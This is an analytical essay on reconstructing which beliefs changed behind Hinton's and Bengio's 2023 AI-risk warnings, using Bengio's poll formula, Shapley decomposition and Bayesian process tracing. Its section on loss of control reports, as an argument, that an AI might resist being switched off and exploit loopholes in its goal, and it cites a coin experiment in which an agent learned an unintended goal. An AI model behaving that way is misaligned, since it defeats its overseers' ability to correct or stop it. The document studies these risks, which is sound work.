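# Reconstructing what changed in individual experts' AI risk assessments from their 2023 public statements

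## What did the 2023 warnings say, and which beliefs could have changed?

In the spring and summer of 2023, several of the scientists who laid the foundations of modern artificial intelligence said publicly that they had become more worried about it. The best known was Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks (programs that loosely imitate the brain and learn from examples) underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT. On 1 May the New York Times reported that Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, summarised the interview for Fortune the same day, under a headline about how hard it is to stop "bad actors from using it for bad things". Lower down, the article quoted Hinton saying that companies should not scale the technology up "until they have understood whether they can control it". It then repeated a forecast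 he had given CBS in March. Until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but he now thought it might take 20 years or less.

A reader of that article cannot tell what Hinton had changed his mind about, if anything. He could have given the same interview if he had grown more afraid of criminals and dictators, had only shortened a forecast, or had lost faith in engineers' ability to control what they build. He could also have believed all of it for years and just left a job that made it awkward to say. Most of the prominent warnings of 2023 are ambiguous in the same way, and the only way to resolve the ambiguity is to examine each person's beliefs one at a time.

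### The main statements, in order

- 22 March: the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Propaganda, lost jobs, replacement by nonhuman minds and loss of control appear in it as four questions in a row. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, signed on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (Mila is the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded).
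- 1 to 3 May: Hinton spoke to the New York Times and the BBC, then to MIT Technology Review, and then by video to that magazine's EmTech Digital conference. The Associated Press' *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions* combined the conference talk with an interview in which Bengio named cyberattacks, disinformation and threats to democracy as the main concern.
- 22 May: Bengio (2023), in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, set out definitions, hypotheses and claims about AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm.
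- 30 May: Hinton, Bengio and the heads of several AI companies put their names to one sentence ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The text is in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).
- 24 June: Bengio answered common objections in *FAQ on catastrophic AI risks* (2023), which also contains a poll for experts.
- 25 July: Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, addressed a US Senate subcommittee. The other witnesses were Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic.
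- August: for a meeting on 3 August, Bengio (2023), in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, gave misuse a time frame of its own, one to three years. The same month brought a more personal essay, Bengio's *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*.

### Misuse and loss of control

Two kinds of catastrophe keep turning up in these texts, often in the same paragraph.

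Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm, and the system does what they want. Bengio gave the senators the example of an AI trained on molecular biology data, which a chemist can use to design a medicine and someone else can use to design a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, calls this "malicious use" and includes fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons in the category.

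Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims that people did not intend and can no longer correct. In his testimony, Bengio compared giving an AI a goal to writing a contract. No contract can list every circumstance, so the other party can follow its wording and still defeat its purpose. A very capable system whose goal has such a gap would have a reason to resist being switched off, even if nobody asked it to stay on, because being off would prevent it from reaching the goal. Bengio argued that patching the goal afterwards is a poor remedy because people tend to find a loophole only after a system has exploited it, and the first exploit by a powerful enough system may do irreparable damage.

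Many harms from AI fit neither category. For example, when a loan-scoring program treats Black applicants worse because it was trained on biased data, nobody intends the harm, and the program's owners can switch it off.

Misuse and loss of control also overlap. The simplest scenario in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* starts with a person who wants to destroy all or part of humanity and deliberately builds an uncontrollable AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that someone might direct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that AI should be freer. In such cases misuse causes loss of control, so a speaker who mentions "bad actors" may be thinking of either the misuse or the resulting loss of control.

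### The four beliefs

Any fear of these outcomes depends on several more specific beliefs, and a person can change one of them while keeping the others. Four of these beliefs matter most for the 2023 warnings.

A timeline belief is a view of how soon AI will match or exceed human ability. Hinton expressed one in the interview behind the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, saying that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people, "But I think they soon may be." Praise of present systems is not a timeline belief, though readers often mistake it for one. On 3 May, for example, Bengio told the Associated Press that the latest language models already passed the Turing test, meaning that people chatting with them could not tell them from a human. Someone could accept that claim about the systems of 2023 and still expect AI to take another fifty years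 to match human ability. Bengio did not expect it to take that long, but he did tell the Senate that AI still lacked some aspects of reasoning.

A capability-ceiling belief is a view of how far AI can eventually surpass human ability, regardless of when. Hinton expressed one when he told MIT Technology Review, "They will be much more intelligent than us in the future," a remark quoted in WHYY's *4 dangers that most worry AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton*. The usual argument for a high ceiling starts with hardware. Many copies of one model can run on different machines, learn from different data, and pool what they have learned by exchanging parameters, the numbers in which a neural network stores its learning. People have to share what they learn by talking, at about 39 bits a second according to Bengio's August essay. On this argument, a machine that learned only as well as a person would soon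 overtake every person, whether it arrived in 2030 or 2130. Bengio's essay accordingly treats "when" and "what capabilities to expect" as separate factors.

Hinton also said, in the interview that WHYY summarised, that GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any single human. This remark about knowledge is the one most easily confused with a claim that AI has a high ceiling. Having more knowledge than people doesn't imply being able to outthink them, since a library also holds more facts than any of its readers.

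Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people meant it to do. A person's alignment-difficulty belief is their view of how hard it is to achieve that match reliably in a capable system. Bengio expressed such a belief clearly in the *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, where he supposed an AI that understands human wishes perfectly well and added that "this doesn't mean that it will do what we want it to do". Hinton's advice to hold off scaling until companies know whether they can control the technology is weaker evidence that he thought alignment was hard, because a researcher who expects it to be easy could still want to check first.

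Some sentences can't be sorted. Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton told the EmTech audience people need to find a way to make sure that machines smarter than them act for their benefit, and to do so in a world where bad actors want robot soldiers. "And it seems very hard to me," Hinton concluded. He could have meant the engineering, the bad actors, or only the combination of the two.

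Finally, an ease-of-misuse belief is a view of how easily people with bad aims could use AI to cause grave harm. Bengio stated one when he told the senators that AI would put dangerous capabilities within reach of "a much broader swath of non-experts and malicious actors". "Broader" implies that AI removes an obstacle of skill or money that used to stop people. By contrast, Hinton's remark that Vladimir Putin would not hesitate to build hyper-intelligent robots to kill Ukrainians is a judgement of the character of one man, who has a state's resources behind him. Someone could have made the same judgement with equal conviction in 2015 while thinking such robots close to impossible.

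Bengio's FAQ shows how such beliefs combine into one overall risk estimate, and also how hard it is to keep them apart. Its poll asks experts for the probability of four statements:

- A: within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately set such an AI a catastrophic goal.
- C: given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
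- D: if A happens, and B or C follows, existing defences will protect us.

The risk is then roughly the probability of A, times the probability that at least one of B and C happens, times the probability that the defences fail. B is close to the belief about ease of misuse, and C is close to the belief about alignment difficulty, though C also depends on how careless people are. A is harder to match to a single belief because it includes a date, a price and the word "superhuman". A respondent would raise their probability of A if they now expected AI sooner, or if they now thought it could surpass humans by more. Finding out which belief had changed would require another question.

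### Four reasons for a new warning

Once the beliefs are sorted, the next step is to ask whether any of them changed, because people sometimes start to warn about AI without changing their beliefs about it. Suppose a hypothetical researcher, Vera Holm, has never spoken publicly about AI risk. In May 2023 she tells a newspaper, "I am afraid we may lose control of these systems." At least four different histories could explain her statement.

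In one of them, Holm has made an update, meaning a change in a belief. In 2021 she gave human-level AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2040. Then she spent a month using GPT-4, and now she gives it a 50 percent chance.

In another case, Holm said 50 percent in 2021 and says 50 percent today. In 2021 she gave that answer on a questionnaire and forgot it the same day. Since the winter her students have asked her about it every week, and she has trouble sleeping. Salience, the attention she gives to a belief she already held, has grown. People can notice this difference in themselves. In the August essay, Bengio recalled having understood an argument about misalignment intellectually some years earlier without having "fully digested what it meant emotionally".

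Another possibility is that Holm has been saying the same thing to colleagues for years, and her consulting contract with an AI company ended in April. She may then have become freer to speak publicly, or more willing to because other scientists had spoken first. Both freedom and willingness mattered in 2023. Hinton told MIT Technology Review that he could not discuss AI safety without considering Google's business "as long as I'm paid by Google", Fortune (2023) reported. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted the preamble to the extinction statement, which said that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks and that the statement was kept short to overcome this.

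In the last history, Holm has changed her mind about politics and what should be done, but her estimate of the danger is the same as before. She used to think that public alarm would produce clumsy laws and that researchers should fix the problem quietly. After watching companies race one another to release chatbots, she decided that quiet work would not be enough and called a journalist.

These histories probably overlap in real people. A scientist who shortens a forecast will tend to think about it more, and may then resign to talk about it.

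### What hangs on the difference

A remedy that addresses one of the four beliefs may do little for another. In the testimony, Bengio listed four things governments could act on: who has access to powerful AI, whether it is misaligned, how much raw intellectual power it has, and how much it can do in the world. Someone newly convinced that misuse is easy will want to restrict access, and will worry about open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall such models after release and that users can remove their safeguards more easily. Strict access rules do much less against a misaligned system run by a careful, well-meaning laboratory, so someone who fears misalignment will ask for alignment research and better monitoring, or for the ban Bengio proposed on powerful systems that nobody has convincingly shown to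 be safe. Someone who believes AI's abilities have a high ceiling has reason to favour limits on the computing power used in training. A shorter timeline mostly makes action more urgent. Bengio called the prospect of human-level AI within five years particularly worrying because scientists, regulators and international bodies would probably need longer than that to prepare.

These beliefs mostly depend on different evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes one trend relevant to timelines. The length of task that AI agents can complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that trend stalled, a person with a short timeline ought to lengthen it, but would have no reason to think alignment any easier. For ease of misuse, the relevant evidence is whether a novice gets further towards a weapon with AI than without it. Several developers could not rule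 this out in 2025 and released new models with extra safeguards. The belief about the ceiling is the hardest of the four to test in advance, because the case for it in 2023 rested largely on comparing computers with brains.

Researchers have also run experiments on alignment difficulty, some of them very simple. In one that the report describes, they trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a different goal from the one they intended, and its behaviour during training had not revealed this.

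## How can the same rise in concern come from different beliefs?

Someone who says their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe has gone from 3 percent to 17 percent hasn't explained why it changed. The poll in Bengio's June 2023 FAQ, which he tried on himself first, shows this well because a person can change each of its four answers separately.

### The formula

Write PA, PB, PC and PD for the probabilities of the poll's four statements: cheap superhuman AI within ten years (A), a catastrophic goal given on purpose (B), an AI made autonomous and dangerously misaligned (C), and adequate existing defences (D). Bengio put the risk at approximately

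PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

The middle term is the probability that at least one of B and C happens. The probability that nobody sets a catastrophic goal is 1 − PB, and the probability that nobody makes the system misaligned is 1 − PC. Multiplying these gives the probability that neither B nor C happens, and subtracting the product from 1 gives the middle term. Adding PB to PC would count futures containing both events twice and could produce a probability above 100 percent. The last term is 1 − PD because PD is the only one of the four probabilities that reduces the risk as it rises.

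The other three statements are conditional on A, so a respondent who thinks superhuman AI is a century away must still answer B by imagining that it comes within ten years. Some respondents probably don't, because that is an odd thing to imagine. All four statements are also conditional on society and its regulations staying as they are, so a respondent who had become more hopeful about regulation could not record that change.

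If PA = 0.1, PB = 0.3, PC = 0.4 and PD = 0.5, the chance of escaping both B and C is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so the chance of at least one of them is 0.58. Defences fail half the time, so the conditional risk, meaning the risk if A happens, is 0.58 × 0.5 = 0.29. Multiplying by PA gives an overall risk of 0.029, or about 3 percent.

### One total, several sets of beliefs

Suppose three hypothetical colleagues, Lind, Okafor and Reyes, all held exactly these views in 2021. In 2023, each tells a reporter that the risk is about 17 percent.

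| | PA | PB | PC | PD | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three in 2021 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 2.9% |
| Lind in 2023 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 17.4% |
| Okafor in 2023 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 17.3% |
| Reyes in 2023 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 17.3% |

Lind has changed her mind only about A. Okafor has moved less on A, but she has doubled her estimate of the chance of a misaligned system and is somewhat less confident in the defences. Reyes agrees with Okafor about A and D, but his new worry is that someone will deliberately give the AI a catastrophic goal. A reporter who prints only the 17 percent figure will make it sound as if all three changed their minds in the same way.

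The total does put a lower limit on PA, because the other terms can't exceed 1. Starting from a PA of 0.1, the three colleagues couldn't have reached 17 percent just by becoming more pessimistic about alignment and human nature. They must all have raised PA to at least 0.17. But readers can conclude this only if they know the old PA and know that both estimates cover the same ten years. Experts who give a probability of doom often mean this century, or ever, and may have been nearly certain all along that superhuman AI would arrive within that time.

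An unchanged total is just as hard to interpret. If PA rises from 0.1 to 0.2 while PD rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the risk is still 2.9 percent, even though the respondent has changed both estimates substantially.

Different beliefs can also produce nearly the same estimate when the risk is split in other ways. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses four probabilities: that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives (p1), that it takes over the important decisions (p2), that its goals are misaligned with human flourishing (p3), and that an AI which starts out aligned cannot correct its goals when they later turn out to be wrong (p4). The total risk is p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4. Someone who gives all four a value of 0.5 gets 19 percent. Someone who is certain that such AI will arrive, but gives takeover and misalignment 0.3 each and p4 0.5, gets 20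 percent.

Growiec and Prettner set rows like these beside well-known people's published estimates, but warn that the component values are their own illustrations and should not be attributed to anyone named. As far as they knew, nobody had asked experts for the components. Bengio asked some AI researchers different questions of his own in 2023, but he mentions their answers in the FAQ only to support the view that the missing pieces of superhuman AI may come within a decade, and he gives no figures.

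Some changes in a total may not reflect any change of belief worth explaining. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, multiplied the probabilities of six premises to reach about 5 percent, but said his central estimate for the same argument varied between roughly 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations were salient to him. The sixfold rise in the table would fit within that tenfold range if it began at 1.5 percent instead of 2.9. Carlsmith also left out scenarios in which AI gives the wrong people power, so a new fear of misuse could not have raised his figure.

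### Dividing a rise between two changes

Lind's whole rise comes from PA. Okafor's is harder to break down because both her PA and her conditional risk rose. Her PA went from 0.1 to 0.3, and her conditional risk went from 0.29 to about 0.58 (0.86 for at least one of B and C, times 0.67 for failed defences). Using the rounded 0.58, her total rose from 2.9 to 17.4 percent, or 14.5 percentage points. How many of those points are due to timing?

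The share of the rise that comes from timing depends on which factor changes first, and both orders give a correct calculation. If PA changes first, moving it from 0.1 to 0.3 while the conditional risk is still 0.29 adds 5.8 points, and the later change in conditional risk adds 8.7. Timing then explains two-fifths of the rise. If the conditional risk changes first, it adds only 2.9 points because PA is still 0.1, and the later change in PA adds 11.6. Timing then explains four-fifths of the rise.

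The total is the area of a rectangle whose width is PA and whose height is the conditional risk. When both sides grow, the rectangle gains a strip from the extra width (5.8 points), a strip from the extra height (2.9 points), and a corner that exists only because both grew (another 5.8 points). The corner counts toward whichever change comes second.

Economists often face this problem, such as when they ask how much of a rise in inequality comes from wages and how much from taxes. Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, solved it with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain among players. Each factor gets the average of what it adds over every possible order of changing the factors. For Okafor, timing gets the average of 5.8 and 11.6, which is 8.7 points, and the rest gets the average of 8.7 and 2.9, which is 5.8. In the picture,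 each factor gets its own strip and half of the corner.

*A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) lists four advantages that no other method combines. The shares add up exactly to the whole, they don't depend on the order in which the factors are considered, and a factor that makes no difference gets a share of zero. The shares also scale with the outcome, so switching from percentage points to deaths per thousand would not change the proportions.

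The method also works for more than two factors. Splitting "the rest" into C and D and averaging over all six orders gives Okafor about 8.5 points for timing (A), 3.4 for C and 2.5 for D. B gets zero because she didn't change it. The share for timing was 8.7 before the split. It fell mainly because the shares depend slightly on how the factors are grouped, and only a little because of rounding.

The averages are a convention for dividing the increase between the two changes, not a finding about how Okafor's thinking developed. If dated statements showed that she had shortened her timeline in March and lost confidence in alignment and defences in June, no averaging would be needed. Her estimate would have risen by 5.8 percentage points in the spring, to 8.7 percent, and by another 8.7 points in the summer. The June change would still look large partly because it came second. Describing the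 changes as multiples avoids this problem. PA tripled and the conditional risk doubled, so the total rose sixfold.

Most of the inputs are missing for the real people who gave warnings in 2023, because few of them had ever put a number on even one of the four terms, let alone done so twice. Even without numbers, if a person's timelines and something else both changed, there may be no single answer to how much of the rise in concern came from timelines.

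### Difficulty and time

So far timing and alignment have been separate terms. In practice a change in the first can drag the second along with it.

Suppose someone thinks that learning to align a superhuman AI will take 20 years of work. If she expects such an AI in 40 years, she will expect researchers to finish with 20 years to spare. If she then comes to expect it in 10 years, she will expect them to be half done when it arrives. She will be much more afraid of misaligned AI, and may well say so, even though she hasn't changed her mind about how hard alignment is.

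Nobody is really that certain about how long the work will take. Say she gives a one in four chance that 5 years would be enough, a one in two chance that it takes 20, and a one in four chance that it takes 60. With 40 years available, the chance of finishing in time is 75 percent, and with 10 years it is 25 percent. (This treats the work as calendar years. If twice as many researchers could do it in half the time, a sudden rush into the field would make up for part of the loss. Some problems don't divide up that way.)

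McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, turned the idea into a simple model. He guessed that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower the risk by about one percentage point, so the problem would take about 50 years to solve. He called these estimates very uncertain. On his figures, the risk is 10 percent if the AI arrives after 40 years and 40 percent if it arrives after 10. Someone could therefore go from 10 to 40 percent by expecting the AI 30 years sooner, or by still expecting it in 40 years but deciding that each year of research removes only a quarter of a point. In the second case, the problem would take 200 years to solve, and the person's belief about alignment difficulty would have changed.

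How strongly timing pulls on alignment is itself a matter of opinion. A forecaster posting as elifland (2022), in *Forecasting thread*, gave a separate risk of catastrophe for each period in which human-level AI might arrive:

| Arrival | Chance of arriving then | Risk of catastrophe if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% |
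| After 2060 | 38% | 45% |

Weighting the risk for each arrival period by the chance that AI arrives then gives 50 percent overall. The risk is 10 points lower if AI arrives after 2060 than if it arrives in the 2030s, while McAleese's model shows a 30-point drop over a similar span. The reasons elifland gave explain the smaller drop. In some of the futures that go well, alignment is fairly easy, and extra years hardly matter. In others it takes hard technical work, and extra years help, though perhaps less than expected, because a longer wait need not mean more time to study powerful systems. In still others, success depends on governments and companies agreeing to slow down, and elifland wasn't sure whether a later date would make that more or less likely. If elifland had become certain in 2022 that AI would arrive between 2025 and 2030, the overall estimate would have risen only from 50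 to 60 percent.

Someone who shortens their timeline could even become less worried about alignment. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) concludes that the risk of AI takeover is probably lower if powerful AI comes later, partly because more people will have worked on the problem and partly because progress at that point is likely to be slower. But it also raises a serious consideration that could persuade someone otherwise. Present systems learn from human writing and so pick up a good understanding of human values, which may make them unusually easy to align. Powerful AI will probably be of this kind if it comes soon, but it may not be if it comes late.

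Bengio's poll has some protection against the confusion, though one has to look closely at the wording to see it. Statement C supposes that A is true, and A has a limit of ten years. A careful respondent who expected superhuman AI in 40 years was therefore already picturing its arrival within ten when she chose her PC. When her forecast shortens to ten years, she should raise PA and leave PC more or less alone, as Lind did. (Arrival in two years is still worse than arrival in nine.)

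Most public estimates have no such limit, so they are easy to misread. For example, someone might be sure that superintelligence will come this century, accept McAleese's figures, and move her expected date from 40 years away to 10. Her chance that it comes this century stays at 100 percent, while her estimate of the risk if it comes rises from 10 to 40 percent. Only her timeline has changed, but a reader who sees both pairs of numbers will conclude that it stayed the same and that she now finds alignment much harder. Asking what she would expect if researchers had 50 years would reveal the mistake, because her answer would be the same before and after.

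### Where the terms and the beliefs come apart

The poll's first three statements only roughly match the beliefs about timelines, ease of misuse and alignment difficulty, and each mismatch can mislead a reader in a different way.

PA can rise because of price alone. Someone who always thought a government with a vast budget could build superhuman AI by 2030, and who then learns that a midsize company could afford it, has changed their mind only about cost. The ten-year limit causes a subtler problem because it moves with the calendar. Someone who has always firmly expected superhuman AI in 2035 should have given A a low probability in 2023 but a high one in 2026. Someone whose expected date moved from 60 years away to 15 has made a large update, but most of it doesn't show up in PA.

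Cost also affects the other terms, because it determines how many people will have the technology. Suppose each organisation that builds a superhuman AI has a 1 percent chance of making it dangerously misaligned, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is about 10 percent with ten such organisations and 63 percent with a hundred. PC rises more than sixfold even though alignment is no harder. Conversely, Bengio remarked that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would cut the overall probability by almost as much. If everyone with access is equally dangerous and acts independently, such a cut would reduce the 0.58 in the worked example about 670-fold.

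C begins with a human choice, so a person may think it likely and still be optimistic about the technical problem. In the FAQ, Bengio was quite confident that people could build safe superhuman "oracles", which would answer questions and have no goals. He worried that somebody would then wrap such a system in a program that lets it act, as the makers of Auto-GPT had done with ChatGPT. A respondent who raised PC after reading about Auto-GPT might have changed their view of what programmers will do without changing their view of how hard alignment is.

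B has the opposite defect: it leaves out most of what makes misuse easy or hard. It covers only whether someone will give the AI a goal that would be catastrophic if achieved. Someone had already done this as a joke with a much weaker system, Chaos-GPT, which Bengio mentions and which was told to destroy humanity. A respondent who expected the same to happen with more powerful AI could set PB at 0.95 and still doubt that an ordinary person could do much damage with it. That doubt would have to go into PD. With PB that high, even a large loss of confidence in alignment would barely change the total. If PC doubled from 0.4 to 0.8, the chance of at least one of B and C would rise only from 0.97 to 0.99.

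Some misuse falls outside the poll because B applies only to superhuman AI. A biologist who thinks superhuman AI is impossible, but who has just become very afraid that a chatbot will help someone make a pathogen, would have to answer zero to A and would get a risk of zero. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, object in general to multiplying every risk factor together, because a single zero makes the whole product zero, and they want a specific justification for each pathway where this is done. Requiring A is reasonable for Bengio's poll, which was about rogue AIs.

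The formula also treats B and C as independent once A is true. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to assume that misuse and misalignment are independent, and wide access to powerful AI would make both more likely. The resulting error is small, though, and matters little compared with the other problems. With PB at 0.3 and PC at 0.4, the chance of at least one is 0.4 if B only ever happens alongside C, and 0.7 if the two never happen together, so the total lies between 2 and 3.5 percent.

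A different kind of dependence, between a respondent's uncertainty about PA and their uncertainty about the conditional risk, can matter more. Suppose a respondent gives even odds to two pictures of the world. In one, progress is easy and hard to control, with PA at 0.9 and a conditional risk of 0.5. In the other, progress is slow and manageable, with both at 0.1. The average PA is 0.5 and the average conditional risk is 0.3, and multiplying those gives 15 percent. But the risk is 45 percent in the first picture and 1 percent in the second, so the correct average is 23 percent. Bengio's instruction to average the product over a distribution, rather than multiply the averages, avoids this error. Because of this dependence, even a complete list of someone's four best guesses might not reproduce their total.

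The remaining belief, about the capability ceiling, has no term of its own. Bengio called an AI superhuman if it outperforms people on a vast array of tasks, so A is equally true whether the AI is slightly better than people or beyond anything they could follow. But the difference mattered a great deal to him. He was most concerned about an algorithmic improvement that produces a sudden jump, perhaps to "much above human intelligence". He also argued that a slight misalignment does more damage the greater the gap in intelligence, and that society had developed its protections against human opponents. Someone who came to share his view of how far AI can go would therefore enter it mainly under D, and perhaps partly under C. If PD alone fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the total would rise from 2.9 to 5.2 percent, and anyone reading the four numbers would think the respondent had changed their mind about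 the world's defences.

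## What counts as evidence that one particular belief changed?

The experts who gave warnings in 2023 left mostly interviews, lectures and essays, so anyone asking which belief changed has to rely on their wording. Political scientists have a similar problem when they try to explain one event, such as a tax reform, from speeches, archives and the accounts of people who may misremember or distort what happened. They use process tracing, in which they test rival explanations of a single case against detailed evidence from within it. This method also works well for explaining one person's change of mind.

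### Turning transcripts into claims

Six steps take a coder, meaning whoever does the reconstruction, from a pile of transcripts to a verdict on each belief.

1. Collect the person's statements about AI in full and put them in date order. Excerpts are risky because an editor short of space may cut the very words, such as "I used to think", that report a change. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, also suggests starting with a timeline.
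2. Look for a baseline for each of the four beliefs: what the person said on the same question before the supposed change, with its date. As Collier points out, nobody can trace a change without good "snapshots" of particular moments.
3. Split each statement into single claims, since one sentence may touch on two or three beliefs.
4. Code each claim by belief, by direction (sooner or later, harder or easier), by tense, and by explicitness, which is whether the speaker stated the belief or the coder had to infer it.
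5. Grade each claim as evidence of a change.
6. Write "unknown" for any belief that has no baseline, unless the person described the change directly.

Suppose a fictional researcher, Ines Falk, tells a newspaper in April 2023: "I used to think we had fifty years, and now I would say fifteen. GPT-4 passed exams that I expected to take decades. We do not know how to control it, and of course criminals will want it." A coder would find four claims in this statement.

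| Claim | Belief | Direction | Tense | Explicitness | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty years before, fifteen now | Timeline | Sooner | Past and present | Stated | Before-and-after statement |
| Exams passed decades early | Timeline | Sooner | Past | Partly inferred | Reason for the change |
| "We do not know how to control it" | Alignment difficulty | Hard | Present | Partly inferred | Level |
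| Criminals will want it | Ease of misuse | None | Future | Inferred | Mention |

The last claim is about what criminals want, and it leaves open how much they could do.

Now suppose the coder finds a 2016 lecture in which Falk called the control of advanced AI "ordinary engineering". That lecture gives the alignment-difficulty belief a baseline. The coder can compare it with her 2023 remark about control, which on its own showed only where her belief stood that year. The coder finds no earlier remark about misuse, and Falk has never discussed how far AI could surpass people, so the coder writes "unknown" for both of those beliefs. "Unchanged" would be a mistake, because that finding also needs a baseline.

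### Ranking the evidence

The most useful evidence is an explicit before-and-after statement, in which the speaker gives an old answer and a new answer to the same question. The speaker also has to name the belief. "I used to be relaxed about AI and now I am frightened" reports a change in overall concern, but a coder can't tell from it which of the four beliefs explains the change.

The next strongest evidence is a dated contrast, in which the coder finds a difference between two statements the speaker made at different times. The usual problem is that the two statements answered slightly different questions. Falk's audience in 2016 may have had factory robots in mind, and the journalist in 2023 was asking about chatbots. But unlike a before-and-after statement, a dated contrast doesn't depend on anyone's memory. If a recording from 2018 turned up in which Falk expected human-level AI in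 twenty years, it would be a better baseline than her recollection that she had expected it in fifty. Twenty years from 2018 and fifteen years from 2023 are both 2038, so she would not have changed her mind about the date.

A stated reason for a change ranks below these. It implies that some belief changed and often gives a clue to which one, but the coder still has to infer it. Falk's remark about exams fits a timeline belief because she was surprised by the speed.

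A statement of what someone currently believes is even weaker evidence of change. "We do not know how to control it" describes how things look to the speaker in April 2023, but someone who had thought so since 2005 could use the same words. "We still do not know how to control it" suggests that the speaker has held the view for some time, while "I no longer think we can control it" would report a change.

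Last comes mere mention, as in "there are also questions of control". The speaker names a subject and commits to no view of it.

This order is only a rule of thumb. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, consider sorting evidence into types unnecessary unless it helps in judging how likely the evidence would be under each explanation. The grades help with that, but when a statement's grade and its likelihood conflict, the coder should go with the likelihood.

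### Weighing a sentence with Bayes' rule

In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) calls evidence diagnostic when it helps distinguish one explanation from another. In his example, a high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence about which illness it is, because so many illnesses cause a fever. Similarly, an expert's public alarm about AI is poor evidence about which of their beliefs changed, because many different changes could cause it.

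Bayes' rule gives the probability that a belief changed, given that the person said a certain sentence. The calculation uses two products. The first is the starting probability of a change times the chance that the person would say the sentence if the belief had changed. The second is the starting probability of no change times the chance that they would say it if the belief had not changed. The probability that the belief changed is the first product divided by the sum of the two.

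Vera Holm, the hypothetical researcher from the earlier example, had never spoken publicly about AI risk before May 2023. A coder might start with a 30 percent probability that Holm came to believe that spring that alignment was harder than she had thought. The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often people who change their minds say so.

Holm tells a reporter, "We do not know how to control it." The coder estimates a 0.6 chance that she would say this if her belief about alignment difficulty had changed and a 0.5 chance if it had not. The statement therefore raises the probability that her belief changed only slightly, from 30 percent to about 34 percent (0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and 0.18 / 0.53 ≈ 0.34).

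Suppose she had instead said, "I used to think we would work out how to control it, and now I don't." People seldom speak so plainly, so the coder puts the chance of her saying this at only 0.3 if her belief changed and 0.02 if it did not. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 gives 0.09 and 0.014, so the probability of a change rises from 30 to about 87 percent. She was less likely to say this than the other sentence whether or not her belief had changed, but it is much better evidence because it was 15 times as likely with a change as without one, compared with 1.2 times for the other sentence. Statisticians call these figures likelihood ratios.

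The first sentence sounds alarming but is weak evidence that Holm changed her mind, because "her belief did not change" covers two different possibilities. Fairfield and Charman recommend replacing a vague "not this" with specific alternatives, so we can split the 70 percent into a 50 percent chance that she always thought alignment hard and a 20 percent chance that she always thought it easy. The chance of her saying that nobody knows how to control AI is 0.66 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, which gives the weighted average of 0.5 used above. Once she has said it, the probabilities are about 34 percent that she changed her mind, 62 percent that she always thought alignment hard, and 4 percent that she always thought it easy. The sentence is therefore good evidence that she now thinks alignment hard, raising the probability from 80 to 96 percent, but most of that increase comes from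 the possibility that she always thought so.

Fairfield and Charman prefer to express likelihood ratios in decibels, which are ten times the base-ten logarithm of the ratio. They cite the statistician I. J. Good's view that people can't reliably detect differences in belief smaller than about one decibel, a ratio of roughly 5 to 4. Holm's first sentence comes to 0.8 decibels. Her explicit statement comes to about 12, well short of the 30 or so (a ratio of a thousand) that Fairfield and Charman suggest for decisive evidence.

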